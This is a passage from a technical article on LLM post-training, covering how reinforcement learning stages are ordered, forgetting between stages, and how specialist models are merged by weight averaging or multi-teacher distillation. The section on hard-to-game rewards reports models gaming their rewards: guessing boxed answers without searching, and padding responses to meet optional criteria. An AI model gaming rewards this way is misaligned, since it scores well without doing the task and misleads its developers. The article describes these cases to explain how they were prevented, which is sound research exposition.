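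SFT also used the most compute of any stage that Chang and colleagues can account for, at about 13 days on 512 GPUs. Much of that time brought no benefit, because scores on held-out tests stopped rising during the first of three passes over the data, even though the training loss kept falling. The team therefore continued from a checkpoint saved at step 3,799 of 7,112.

The coding stage mostly made the model more reliable. Its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose by 7.3 points, while pass@8 rose only from 85.1 to 87.4. Partway through, 11% to 28% of attempts were hitting the 64,000-token limit and were left out of the update. After the team doubled the limit, almost no attempts reached it, and the score rose from 74.5 to 75.9. The team kept the checkpoint with the highest LiveCodeBench score, so a little of the gain is probably luck.

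### Rewards that are hard to game come first

A model can game a reward if it can score well without doing the task. This is hard when the reward depends on whether the model gives the correct price for 12 pens, which is 8. But a reward model that rates how helpful an explanation looks might give a high score to a long, confident explanation that ends in the wrong answer, 24.

Chang and colleagues met such problems in several stages. In the search stage, they initially gave a small bonus for putting the final answer in a box, and the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. In the instruction-following stage, an earlier version of the reward used about ten criteria per task, some of them optional, and the model wrote long, repetitive responses to cover as many as possible. The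 final version scored only what a response had to contain.

The team therefore ran the reasoning and coding stages first, because their rewards come from answer checkers and unit tests, and put RLHF last. The order doesn't strictly follow the type of reward. The instruction-following stage uses a judge model for some criteria, yet it runs before two agent stages with automatically checked rewards. Chang and colleagues reason that the model already followed instructions nearly well enough that it had little to gain from fooling the judge, and they saw no serious gaming in that stage. A team applying this rule has to estimate how easily its model could exploit each reward before training on that reward.

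Running RLHF last means that no other stage builds on bad habits the model may have learned from a gameable reward. It limits the reward's influence only in this sense, since RLHF would take the same number of steps anywhere in the pipeline. The drawback is that no later stage can correct those habits before the model reaches users.

The stages also go from basic skills to more advanced ones. General tool use comes before coding and search agents, and reasoning comes before instruction following. A model that must write exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words and with a certain word appearing once, has to plan its answer, so practice in reasoning should help. Chang and colleagues found that instruction-following training brought larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint, but they give no figures for this.

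They say their order worked but don't claim it is the best. Seven reinforcement learning stages can run in 5,040 orders, and a team can test very few of them.

### Why the changes don't add up

If $s_i$ is the score on one benchmark after stage $i$, the changes across all the stages after SFT must add up to the total improvement:

$$s_8 - s_1 = (s_2 - s_1) + (s_3 - s_2) + \dots + (s_8 - s_7).$$

This works only if the team runs the same test in the same way after every stage. A table of gains on each stage's own targets contains one or two of these terms per benchmark and omits the rest. The scattered GPQA scores for Rufus-Air show how much this matters:

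| Checkpoint | GPQA |
|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2 |
| Reasoning | 73.5 |
| Coding | 67.9 |
| Instruction following | 71.1 and 73.4 (two measurements) |
| General agent | 76.4 |
| Finished model | 75.6 |

Chang and colleagues report GPQA gains of 5.3 points for the reasoning stage, 3.2 for instruction following and 3.0 for the general agent stage. These add up to about 11.5 points, but the finished model scores only 7.4 points above the SFT checkpoint. The main reason is an apparent fall of 5.6 points during the coding stage. Only LiveCodeBench results are reported for that stage, so the fall appears only in the next stage's starting scores.

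Coding training may not have done this damage. The scores of 73.5 and 67.9 come from different stage evaluations, and Chang and colleagues don't say whether these used the same protocol. They measured the instruction-following checkpoint twice and got results 2.3 points apart. If they made four attempts at each of the benchmark's 198 questions, as they usually do, random sampling alone could give the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 2.3 points, which could explain that gap. A fall of 5.6 points is less likely to be chance, so either coding training did harm that later stages repaired, or the evaluations used different settings.

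On SWE-bench Verified, the coding agent stage raised the score from 65.6 to 67.8, and the finished model scored 65.6 again. The difference is 11 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. With four attempts per task, the standard error of the difference from sampling could be as high as 1.5 points, so neither the rise nor the fall is clearly more than noise. The team didn't run the test between the search stage and RLHF, so it can't tell which stage caused the fall, if it was real. The coding agent stage stopped when its compute ran out, well before its gains levelled off.

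Other skills improved in stages that weren't aimed at them. The Multi-challenge score rose from 55.8 after instruction-following training to 65.8 in the finished model, and the IFBench score rose from 57.8 to 63.8 before instruction-following training began. Differences between evaluations complicate these comparisons too. The IFBench score was 80.7 by the end of RLHF in the training run's own test, but 76.9 for the finished model in the main results, a difference larger than the gains from some entire stages.

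### Three models from the same base

Two other developers' post-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air-Base make it possible to hold the base model fixed. One is the official GLM-4.5-Air, and the other is INTELLECT-3, from the company Prime Intellect. Chang and colleagues evaluated all three models themselves:

| Benchmark | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 |
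| AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| IFBench | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| Tau2-Telecom (customer service) | 93.0 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| BrowseComp | 37.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 |

The three models' scores span about three points on GPQA and five on AIME, but 48 on IFBench and 60 on Tau2-Telecom. The base model probably determines much of their ability in science and competition maths, while their ability to follow precise instructions or work as agents depends much more on whether the developer trained for it.

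These comparisons somewhat favor Rufus-Air. Except for the search tests, the agent benchmarks ran in the same software Amazon used to train Rufus-Air, so it was the only one of the models already trained in that format. On the customer service tests, another language model plays the customer, and changing that model alone can shift a score by up to 23.7 points. Rufus-Air is also the newest of the three, so its developers could choose from more recent public data.

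That data includes outputs from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Chang and colleagues say correctly that they used no distillation teacher of their own, but fine-tuning on these outputs is still a form of distillation. This distillation could explain much of the advantage, because the SFT checkpoint already had 24 points of the finished model's 43-point lead over GLM-4.5-Air on IFBench.

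Stronger models also helped with the reinforcement learning stages. The team kept a coding problem only if GPT-OSS-120B solved it at least once, and used Qwen3-235B to write many of the instruction-following tasks and the code that checks them. The comparison shows how much a careful recipe can add to this base model, but not whether the order of stages was responsible, because the three developers also used different data and amounts of compute.

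### Other orders

Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe a different sequence for a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra. ZAYA1-8B has 8 billion parameters, fewer than 1 billion of them active for each token. After SFT, it went through four stages of reinforcement learning:

1. a warm-up on maths and puzzles
2. a curriculum of 400 tasks whose difficulty adapts to the model
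3. maths and coding, including practice at combining several attempts into one answer
4. chat and instruction following

Like Rufus-Air, ZAYA1-8B began reinforcement learning with problems that code can check and ended with training on chat quality. The main difference is that Rufus-Air was trained on instruction following before its three agent stages, while ZAYA1-8B was trained on it at the very end. Leaving it until the end seems reasonable for ZAYA1-8B, which had no separate agent stages that would depend on following complicated instructions.

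The two models also differed before reinforcement learning began. ZAYA1-8B was trained on long worked reasoning in every phase of pretraining. Its SFT phase covered 660 billion tokens, while one pass over Rufus-Air's SFT data trained the model on 27 billion. The same stage can therefore involve very different amounts of training in two pipelines, and an order that suits one may not suit the other.

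Zyphra's headline maths scores come from the checkpoint before the chat stage. Washbourne and colleagues describe that stage as light polishing that isn't aimed at maths or coding. They may well be right, but scores taken before it can't show whether it did any harm.

Another option is to train conflicting behaviours in separate sequences. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (2026), Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues describe a coding model from JetBrains. They used only SFT and RLVR, but ran them twice from the same starting checkpoint to produce one model that answers directly and another that writes out its reasoning first. Neither behaviour can overwrite the other, but users have to choose between two models.

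### When a stronger checkpoint learns less

Isolating the effect of order requires changing one stage at a time. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at Salesforce with on-policy distillation in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, using Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen3-14B as the teacher. On average across six maths benchmarks and GPQA, the student started at 18.9% and the teacher scored 42.1%.

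They prepared the student in different ways before distilling from the same teacher:

| Preparation | At the start of distillation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 29.2% |
| 25 steps of SFT | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| 75 steps of SFT | 31.3% | 34.7% |
| 150 steps of SFT | 33.4% | 35.3% |
| 348 steps of SFT | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| RLVR | 38.5% | 28.4% |

The student that scored highest before distillation finished with the lowest score. After RLVR it was only 3.6 points behind its teacher, but distillation lowered its score by ten points, to slightly below that of the student with no preparation. As the prepared student's accuracy fell, its probabilities moved steadily closer to the teacher's, which was the stated objective of distillation.

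This can happen because the distillation loss contains no term for correctness. Suppose RLVR has taught a student to solve the pens question by first finding the price of one pen, as in attempt D, and it now gets the answer right every time. Further RLVR would not change this method, but suppose the distillation teacher usually counts packs, as in attempt A. If the student opens with "One" with probability 0.9 and the teacher gives that opening 0.2, the log ratio is $\ln(0.2/0.9) \approx -1.5$, so distillation strongly lowers the probability of the opening even though it is correct.

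Acikgoz and colleagues used a version of the loss that is computed only on the tokens the student sampled. It makes "One" less likely without specifying what should replace it. The student can lose its own well-learned method before it learns the teacher's. A student first trained briefly on the teacher's solutions already counts packs, so the corrections are smaller and mostly refine its method.

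The measurements only partly fit this explanation. At the start of distillation, the reverse KL between student and teacher was 0.10 to 0.14 after SFT and about 0.40 after RLVR. But it was also about 0.38 for the unprepared student, which gained ten points, perhaps because it had less capability to lose.

Acikgoz and colleagues propose another measure, the share of the student's tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. They report that it separates the unprepared student from the RLVR student where the KL does not. It takes little compute to calculate before training, but it is not yet a proven way to choose a teacher, because in their main comparison it led to the same choices as always using the smallest one. They leave the underlying mechanism as an open question.

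Reversing the order gave a much better result. A student distilled for 50 steps and then trained with RLVR for 260 steps reached 43.1%. Longer distillation before RLVR led to lower final scores, between 38.5% and 40.8%. Students that had SFT instead of distillation finished between 33.4% and 36.8%, although on average they started RLVR with slightly higher scores.

The weaker of two checkpoints can be the better start for RLVR. Suppose one model always solves half of the training questions and never solves the other half, while another has a 40% chance of solving each question. The first model is more accurate, but RLVR can't improve it because all its attempts at any question get the same reward. With groups of eight attempts, about 98% of the second model's groups contain both successes and failures, which RLVR can learn from. It is unclear whether something similar gave the distilled students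 their advantage. Acikgoz and colleagues could rule out only a simpler explanation, that the distilled students' outputs were more varied overall.

The distilled students also finished ahead in tests with two smaller models, one from the older Qwen2.5 family. But in those tests they started RLVR with higher scores, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of order.

### Preparing the teacher as well

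The team also improved the teacher with RLVR, which raised its accuracy from 42.1% to about 57%. They then combined this with a short SFT warm-up for the student:

| | Student unprepared | Student with SFT warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 29.2% | 35.3% |
| Teacher after RLVR | 42.2% | 43.8% |

The warm-up alone added 6.1 points and the better teacher alone added 13.0. Together they added 14.6 points. Independent effects would have added 19.1, so the interaction was −4.5 points. Once the student had the better teacher, the warm-up added only 1.6 points.

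A larger teacher did not have the same effect. The student reached 32.7% with an 8B teacher and 29.3% with a 32B one, even though the larger teacher itself scored higher. Fine-tuning the 14B teacher on its own correct solutions didn't help either, because it left the teacher's accuracy almost unchanged. The student seems to have benefited from what the teacher learned through RLVR.

The rise from 29.2% to 43.8% compares runs with the same number of distillation steps, but preparing the teacher took a lot of extra compute. The chosen teacher, a 14B model, had trained for 200 RLVR steps with 64 questions per step and eight attempts per question, or about 102,000 attempts. Distillation used about 51,000 attempts by a 4B model. For a single student, it may be simpler to distil briefly and then run RLVR on the student, an approach that reached 43.1%. Improving the teacher makes more sense if the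 developer can reuse it for several students.

Some of the gain may also come from a longer response limit. The unprepared student's 29.2% matches its score in an earlier set of runs that limited responses to 4,096 tokens, while the listed limit for the prepared versions was 8,192. Most of these results are single runs with one pair of models, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. The ten-point fall after RLVR is much harder to explain by chance. This fall is a concern for recipes that end by distilling several specialists into one student, since that student may already have had reinforcement learning.

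### Forgetting between stages

A model forgets when a later stage lowers its score on something it had learned earlier. For benchmark $j$, we can measure this after stage $k$ by comparing the current score with the best earlier one:

$$F_j = \max_{i<k}\, s_{i,j} - s_{k,j}.$$

This slightly overstates forgetting, since the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be inflated by chance. Even so, the finished Rufus-Air loses only 2.6 points on Seal-0, 2.5 on AIME 2025, 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified and less than one on IFBench and GPQA. Most of these scores come from separate evaluations, so they are rough.

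The later stages probably changed the model too little to erase most skills. Their learning rates were between 1 and 3 millionths, while SFT peaked at 50 millionths, and several ran for only about 30 to 90 rounds of attempts. But a team can only detect forgetting in skills it measures. Before RLHF, Rufus-Air scored 38.6 on creative writing, below the official GLM-4.5-Air's 60.3. Chang and colleagues report no creative writing score for any earlier checkpoint, so the model may have lost this skill during training or never learned it.

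**Replaying old data.** A developer can keep training on some of the earlier data while teaching the model something new. OpenAI tried this with InstructGPT in 2022, after RLHF had made the model worse at several standard language tests. Mixing pretraining updates into RLHF greatly reduced these declines with little effect on the reward. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, lowering the reward considerably and never fully restoring the scores on two reading comprehension tests. This is good evidence for replay in RLHF, but it comes from models much older than those in current pipelines.

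**Training on mixed tasks.** In reinforcement learning, replay means continuing to sample earlier tasks, which turns separate stages into one mixed run. Training Olmo 3 on a mix of domains avoided a loss in chat scores, and adding code barely changed the maths asymptote in the ScaleRL study. But neither experiment compared a mixed run with a sequence of stages on the same tasks, so it is still unclear how much forgetting mixing prevents.

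Mixing tasks can also slow training, since short maths attempts may have to wait for much longer software ones. Separate stages let a team choose different settings for each task. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage limited each attempt to 30,000 tokens, while its search stage allowed 128,000.

A team that keeps its stages separate can still reduce the damage by choosing the data for later stages carefully. Chang and colleagues first ran RLHF on unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and the model became noticeably worse at coding and instruction following. Prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, lowered its scores on scientific reasoning and instruction following. They then removed examples with missing or broken responses from HH-RLHF and trained on the rest. During this final run, none of the benchmarks they monitored moved by more than 1.3 points.

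**Limiting drift.** In the search stage, Chang and colleagues used a small KL penalty and tracked entropy, a measure of how random the model's choices are. Entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and to 0.94 with it. The penalty therefore kept training steadier, but they don't compare coding or science scores with and without it, so we can't tell from this whether it protected older skills. They turned the penalty off in the reasoning stage and for most of the coding stage, and Zyphra used none for ZAYA1-8B.

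Stopping earlier also limits drift. Across nine distillation runs with the 4B student and three teachers, Acikgoz and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 33.1% at step 40 and 30.4% at step 200. They identified this stopping point from completed runs, so a developer with a different student would have to monitor the scores to find a new stopping point.

**Guardrail evaluations.** A guardrail is a benchmark that a stage isn't meant to improve but should not damage. The team used tests of this kind to find the harm from the unfiltered RLHF prompts, and it had to repeat only one stage because it had saved the previous checkpoint.

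Guardrail tests need to be precise enough to detect a loss. During the reasoning stage, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2.8 points and the AIME 2026 score by 2.6. The team accepted these drops because repeated tests of the same checkpoint had differed by 4.6 points on AIME 2025. That is reasonable for one stage, but a test this noisy would also miss a real loss of two points in each of seven stages, which would total 14 points. Comparing each checkpoint with one from several stages earlier, as well as with the previous one, makes a slow decline easier to detect.

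The guardrail benchmarks must also be the same throughout. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the same set of benchmarks after every stage, which makes the apparent fall in GPQA scores during coding training hard to interpret. Running every benchmark each time would be expensive, since one pass over BrowseComp costs a few hundred dollars in search fees alone. A team could instead run a few cheap tests with fixed settings after every stage and run the agent benchmarks only at every second or third checkpoint.

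## Training specialists in parallel and merging them

In a sequence of stages like Rufus-Air's, the people training the search agent have to wait until the coding agent is trained, and changing an early stage means repeating every later one. A single mixed run on all the tasks avoids the waiting. NVIDIA began Nemotron 3 Ultra's reinforcement learning with such a run, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as the number of environments grew, each domain's share of a training batch shrank and the domains became harder to balance.

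Several developers now copy one checkpoint and train each copy for a different domain. Separate teams can then improve coding, mathematics, search and conversation at once without overwriting each other's work. But users want one model, so the developer has to combine these specialists. It can average their weights, fine-tune one model on their outputs, or train one model on its own attempts with the specialists as teachers.

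### Averaging weights

Averaging needs no further training. The specialists all started from the same checkpoint, with weights $\theta_s$, so their own weights $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ correspond one to one:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_k.$$

A more flexible version uses task vectors. A specialist's task vector is the change that its training made, $\tau_k = \phi_k - \theta_s$, and the developer adds these vectors to the starting checkpoint with a chosen strength $\lambda$:

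$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_s + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1/K$ gives the plain average. For small changes, merging alters the score in domain $j$ by about

$$\Delta s_j \approx \lambda\, g_j\cdot\tau_j + \lambda\sum_{k\neq j} g_j\cdot\tau_k,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of that score at the starting checkpoint. The first term comes from the domain's own specialist and the sum comes from all the others. The vectors interfere when the sum is negative. Suppose the maths specialist raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and the coding specialist lowered it to 0.44. With $\lambda = 1$ the merged weight is 0.54, so maths loses more than half of its change and coding gets a change in the wrong direction. The approximation also fails when the specialists have moved far from the start.

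An average of three specialists would keep about a third of each one's gain if the other two task vectors had no effect on its domain. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open base model with 30 billion parameters, then used reinforcement learning to train specialists for maths, instruction following and software engineering. The plain average kept 33% of the specialists' gains over the fine-tuned checkpoint, almost exactly that share. Combining the task vectors with other coefficients kept 86%, which is a lot for a method without training, with 100% kept for instruction following and 73% for maths.

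Merging worked much less well in *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. The six specialists had each gone through large-scale SFT as well as reinforcement learning and had drifted further from the shared checkpoint. Averaging kept 24% of the gains, task vectors kept 37%, and TIES, a variant that tries to resolve conflicts between the vectors before combining them, kept 42%. All three merged models scored slightly below the shared checkpoint on general reasoning and on business tasks that require tools.

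### Fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs

The developer can also have each specialist answer prompts from its own domain, keep the correct answers, and fine-tune a single student model on the combined set. The student is then trained on the tokens each specialist chose, but not on the probabilities the specialist assigned to the alternatives. As in ordinary distillation, it also gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

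In the test by Ma and colleagues, this method kept 82% of the gains. The student slightly exceeded the specialist on instruction following but kept only 65% of the gain in software engineering. One plausible reason is that a software repair could take up to 50 turns, and one unusual step early on can lead the student into a situation that none of the examples cover. With Kuaishou's specialists, fine-tuning on correct answers kept 11% of the gains. Training on the specialists' probabilities for every token of their answers raised this to 24%.

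Developers still use specialists' outputs at earlier stages. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi used specialised checkpoints to generate the responses for the SFT stage that came before reinforcement learning.

### Distilling from several teachers

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash, extends on-policy distillation from one teacher to many. Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, describe these steps:

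1. Fine-tune a base model on broad data. Every specialist and the student start from this checkpoint.
2. Train a specialist for each domain with reinforcement learning, using whatever rewards and settings suit that domain, then freeze its weights.
3. Draw a batch of prompts from all domains and have the student make one attempt at each.
4. Send each attempt to the teacher for that prompt's domain, which reads it and returns a probability for every token.
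5. Move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, then return to step 3 with the updated student.

In its simplest form, the update gives each token the same log ratio as in single-teacher distillation,

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t),$$

which the researchers limit to between −5 and 5. Only the teacher changes from one prompt to the next. A bug report goes to the coding teacher and the pens question to the maths teacher, and neither has a say in the other's domain. Once training ends, the developer no longer needs the teachers and serves only the student.

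Xiaomi's recipe for MiMo-V2-Flash adds an ordinary reward to this coefficient, so the student can get credit for a correct attempt even where the teacher would have written something else. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same addition in the later MiMo-V2.5 as a way to keep one teacher's ability from limiting the student.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. The coefficient above depends only on the token that the student sampled. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that such estimates are noisy and often make training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take too much memory, so the system stores the outputs of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs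 them. It also sorts the examples by teacher so it holds only one teacher's output layer in memory at a time.

A compromise that takes fewer resources is to use only the teacher's most likely tokens, but the loss then needs a correction. The KL contains a term $p\log(p/q)$ for each token, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ the teacher's. The sum over the whole vocabulary is smallest when $p = q$, but each term by itself is smallest at $p = q/e$, about 37% of $q$. With a partial list, the student could therefore reduce its loss by shifting probability to tokens outside the list. Ma and colleagues add $q - p$ to each term, which moves its minimum to $p = q$.

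None of these versions was best in every test. In Ma's test, the sampled-token version kept 94% of the gains and the version using the teacher's top 64 tokens kept 91%. NVIDIA found that matching the distribution never helped and did worse on some agent tests. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) favours matching several tokens for a document-reading student with only 0.8 billion parameters.

### The test against mixed and sequential training

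Ma and colleagues again provide the most useful comparison, because all the methods started from the same checkpoint. The table shows the share of each specialist's gain that the combined model kept.

| Method | Maths | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
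| Task vectors | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on specialists' outputs | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Plain average of weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

Distillation beats sequential training by a large margin, mainly in maths. The sequential run covered instruction following, then maths, then software engineering, and its maths scores fell during the last stage. But the team tried only this order, and does not report using remedies for forgetting like those used on Rufus-Air.

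The lead over mixed training is much less certain. Nearly two thirds of it comes from software engineering, where the distilled model solved 252 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and the mixed model solved 244. Each model attempted the tasks once, so a difference of eight could easily be due to chance. On maths the two were practically equal. The method's inventors ran the comparison themselves, with only one training run per method. Their results show that distillation can match a mixed run, but not that it reliably beats one.

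### What the developers of large models report

MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists specialists for search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, but does not give their exact number. It compares the distilled student with its best teacher on twelve benchmarks. On five of these, the "best teacher" was the student itself before distillation, because no specialist did better. On the other seven, the distilled student beat its teacher five times, mostly by less than a point, and scored 73.4 against the teacher's 74.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

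The exception was BrowseComp, the web search test, where the student rose from 42.5 to 45.4 but its teacher scored 51.7. That teacher was the only one of the seven that Xiaomi had trained with SFT alone rather than reinforcement learning. The student's score in creative writing, where no specialist was available, fell from 90.1 to 86.2. A later table for the same model in *MOPD* leaves out both results and adds instruction following, where the student scored 66.7 on IFBench and its teacher 68.9.

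For V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for V3.2 with distillation from more than ten teachers. Each teacher went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its domain. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, each with its own length penalty, so the merged model can answer at once or think for a long time. DeepSeek says distillation avoids the performance losses common in weight merging and mixed training, but it reports no teacher scores or ablation to support this. The switch is evidence that DeepSeek's engineers preferred distillation, but it doesn't show how much the model improved as a result.

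*Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives a much fuller account. NVIDIA ran SFT and mixed reinforcement learning first, then trained more than ten specialists, distilled them into the student, trained some new specialists from the result and distilled again. A selection of the results:

| Benchmark | Before distillation | After round 1 | After round 2 | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
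| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| IFBench | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| HLE (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

Across all eleven benchmarks that NVIDIA lists, the student's average rose from 57.8 to 67.1, closing about 78% of the gap to the teachers' average of 69.8. Most of the gain came in the first round, and part of it came from a short SFT warm-up before distillation. NVIDIA compares the student only with its own earlier checkpoint. A better baseline would have been the mixed run continued with the same amount of compute, since that would probably have improved the scores too.

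Other 2026 models use the same method at different scales. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes using four teachers for an engineering agent. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used the method again for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for Lightning. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among related recipes. Lambert's claim that the latest GPT models also use the method remains unconfirmed.

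### Why some specialists are hard to merge

A specialist's score doesn't reliably predict how much the student can learn from it. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model from outside the pipeline. The student's AIME 2025 score ended at 45.6, almost where it had started, compared with 51.5 under the weaker specialist. With the top-64 loss, training collapsed around step 18 and the score fell to 0.9. At the start, the student's probabilities were further from the larger model's than from the original specialist's, with a KL of about 0.19 instead of 0.04. The Salesforce experiments in the previous section also found that a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student.

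NVIDIA ran into a related problem with its own specialists. Its teams had developed the student and many of the teachers in parallel, often on different SFT data, and straightforward distillation from these teachers worked poorly. A light SFT on examples from the teachers' training data, just before distillation, helped a great deal in two of three domains:

| Benchmark | Student | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Teacher |
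|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

NVIDIA says the warm-up helps because it makes the student's attempts more like those the teachers can judge. That may be right, but the table has no score for the student between the warm-up and distillation, so the SFT alone may account for some of the improvement.

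On HLE, much of the reasoning teacher's lead came from further SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Distillation scores only the student's own attempts. If the student almost never starts on the right line of reasoning, the teacher can mark the wrong lines as unlikely at every token without the student ever being trained on the right one. RLVR has much the same limit when every attempt at a question fails. Merging by distillation therefore works best when a specialist has learned to choose better among things the student already does, and worst when it has learned something new.

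Liang and colleagues show that developers can overcome some of this. On Kuaishou's six specialists, the standard method kept only 30% of the gains, and on the business tasks with tools it left the student 3.6 points below its starting score. Their recipe makes four main changes:

- The student starts from the average of the shared checkpoint and all the specialists. This is a poor final model, but it agrees more often with each teacher about the 32 most likely next tokens.
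- Training concentrates on questions that a specialist solves and the original checkpoint does not.
- Every teacher has equal weight in the loss. Averaging over tokens would otherwise give reasoning answers of 5,500 tokens five times the weight of perception answers of 1,100.
- A frozen copy of the starting student acts as one more teacher, to protect existing skills.

With a short final round for skills that still lagged, the recipe kept 97% of the gains, compared with 80% for the best earlier method. But the specialists were on average only 3.6 points better than the shared checkpoint, so the difference of 17 percentage points amounts to about 0.6 points on the benchmarks, many of which are internal to the company. In an open test with Qwen3-4B and five domains, the gap was narrower, at 97.5% against 94.1%.

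### What the parallel route costs

Ma and colleagues call distillation markedly more sample-efficient than mixed training, because the student matched its teachers after about 25,000 attempts in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while the mixed run needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But this count leaves out the attempts used to train the teachers, about 500,000 in total, which is roughly as many as the whole mixed run used. If software engineering made up 30% of the distillation batches, as listed in the settings, distillation took about another 100,000 attempts, and the full parallel route needed about a fifth more than mixed training.

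Distillation itself takes fairly little compute. The student makes one attempt per prompt instead of eight, and NVIDIA saw no benefit from making more. The teachers only have to process these attempts, which they can do while the student generates others. Adding teachers doesn't increase this work, because each attempt goes to only one of them.

Training specialists in parallel saves time only if the developer has enough machines to run them all at once. It also lets teams work independently, and this benefit depends less on hardware. If the coding team finds a fault in its reward, it restarts only its own specialist, whereas in a mixed run everyone starts again. Teams can choose their own rewards and algorithms, but NVIDIA's trouble with mismatched teachers shows that specialists become harder to merge if teams also choose their own SFT data.

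Specialists trained in parallel also can't build on each other's gains. On Rufus-Air, instruction-following training brought larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint, which a specialist that branches off before the reasoning stage can't do. Developers get around this by combining parallel and sequential training. NVIDIA trained its competitive coding teacher from its reasoning teacher, and repeated rounds of training and merging let every new specialist start from the merged model. In Ma's test, a second round for maths and instruction following raised the student from 94% to 99% of the original specialists' gains.

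No large-scale experiment has compared a carefully tuned sequence, a mixed run and a set of specialists using the same base model, data and total compute. It is also unclear how the losses grow with the number of specialists, because the published recipes, which use from three to more than ten, differ in almost everything else too.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

A merged model can match each specialist on that specialist's benchmark and still fail to use their skills together. Repairing a large program, for example, requires coding, understanding very long texts and using tools, but each training prompt goes to only one teacher.

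Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested three such combinations with Qwen3-8B as the student: coding with agent skills, maths with long texts, and coding with long texts. Average scores on the separate skills improved in all three cases, by 0.5% to 22%. On the combined tasks, the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teachers. For coding with long texts, the student improved on all three tests of the separate skills but did no better than before on questions about long pieces of code.

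That result is worrying but not conclusive for specialists, because the teachers in these tests were outside models chosen for their strength in one of the two skills. They may already have been good at the combined task, which would make them a demanding standard. The student's lack of improvement over its own starting point is better evidence of a problem.

The same study did use specialists from a shared checkpoint in a different test. It trained models on one range of maths problems and measured their scores on harder contests. Distillation from several specialists lowered these scores by 11.2 points, and mixed reinforcement learning lowered them by 15.7. The size of both losses is partly due to how the researchers classified the contests, since they counted a contest as outside the training range if at least one specialist had got noticeably worse at it. The 4.5-point difference in favour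 of distillation is still informative.

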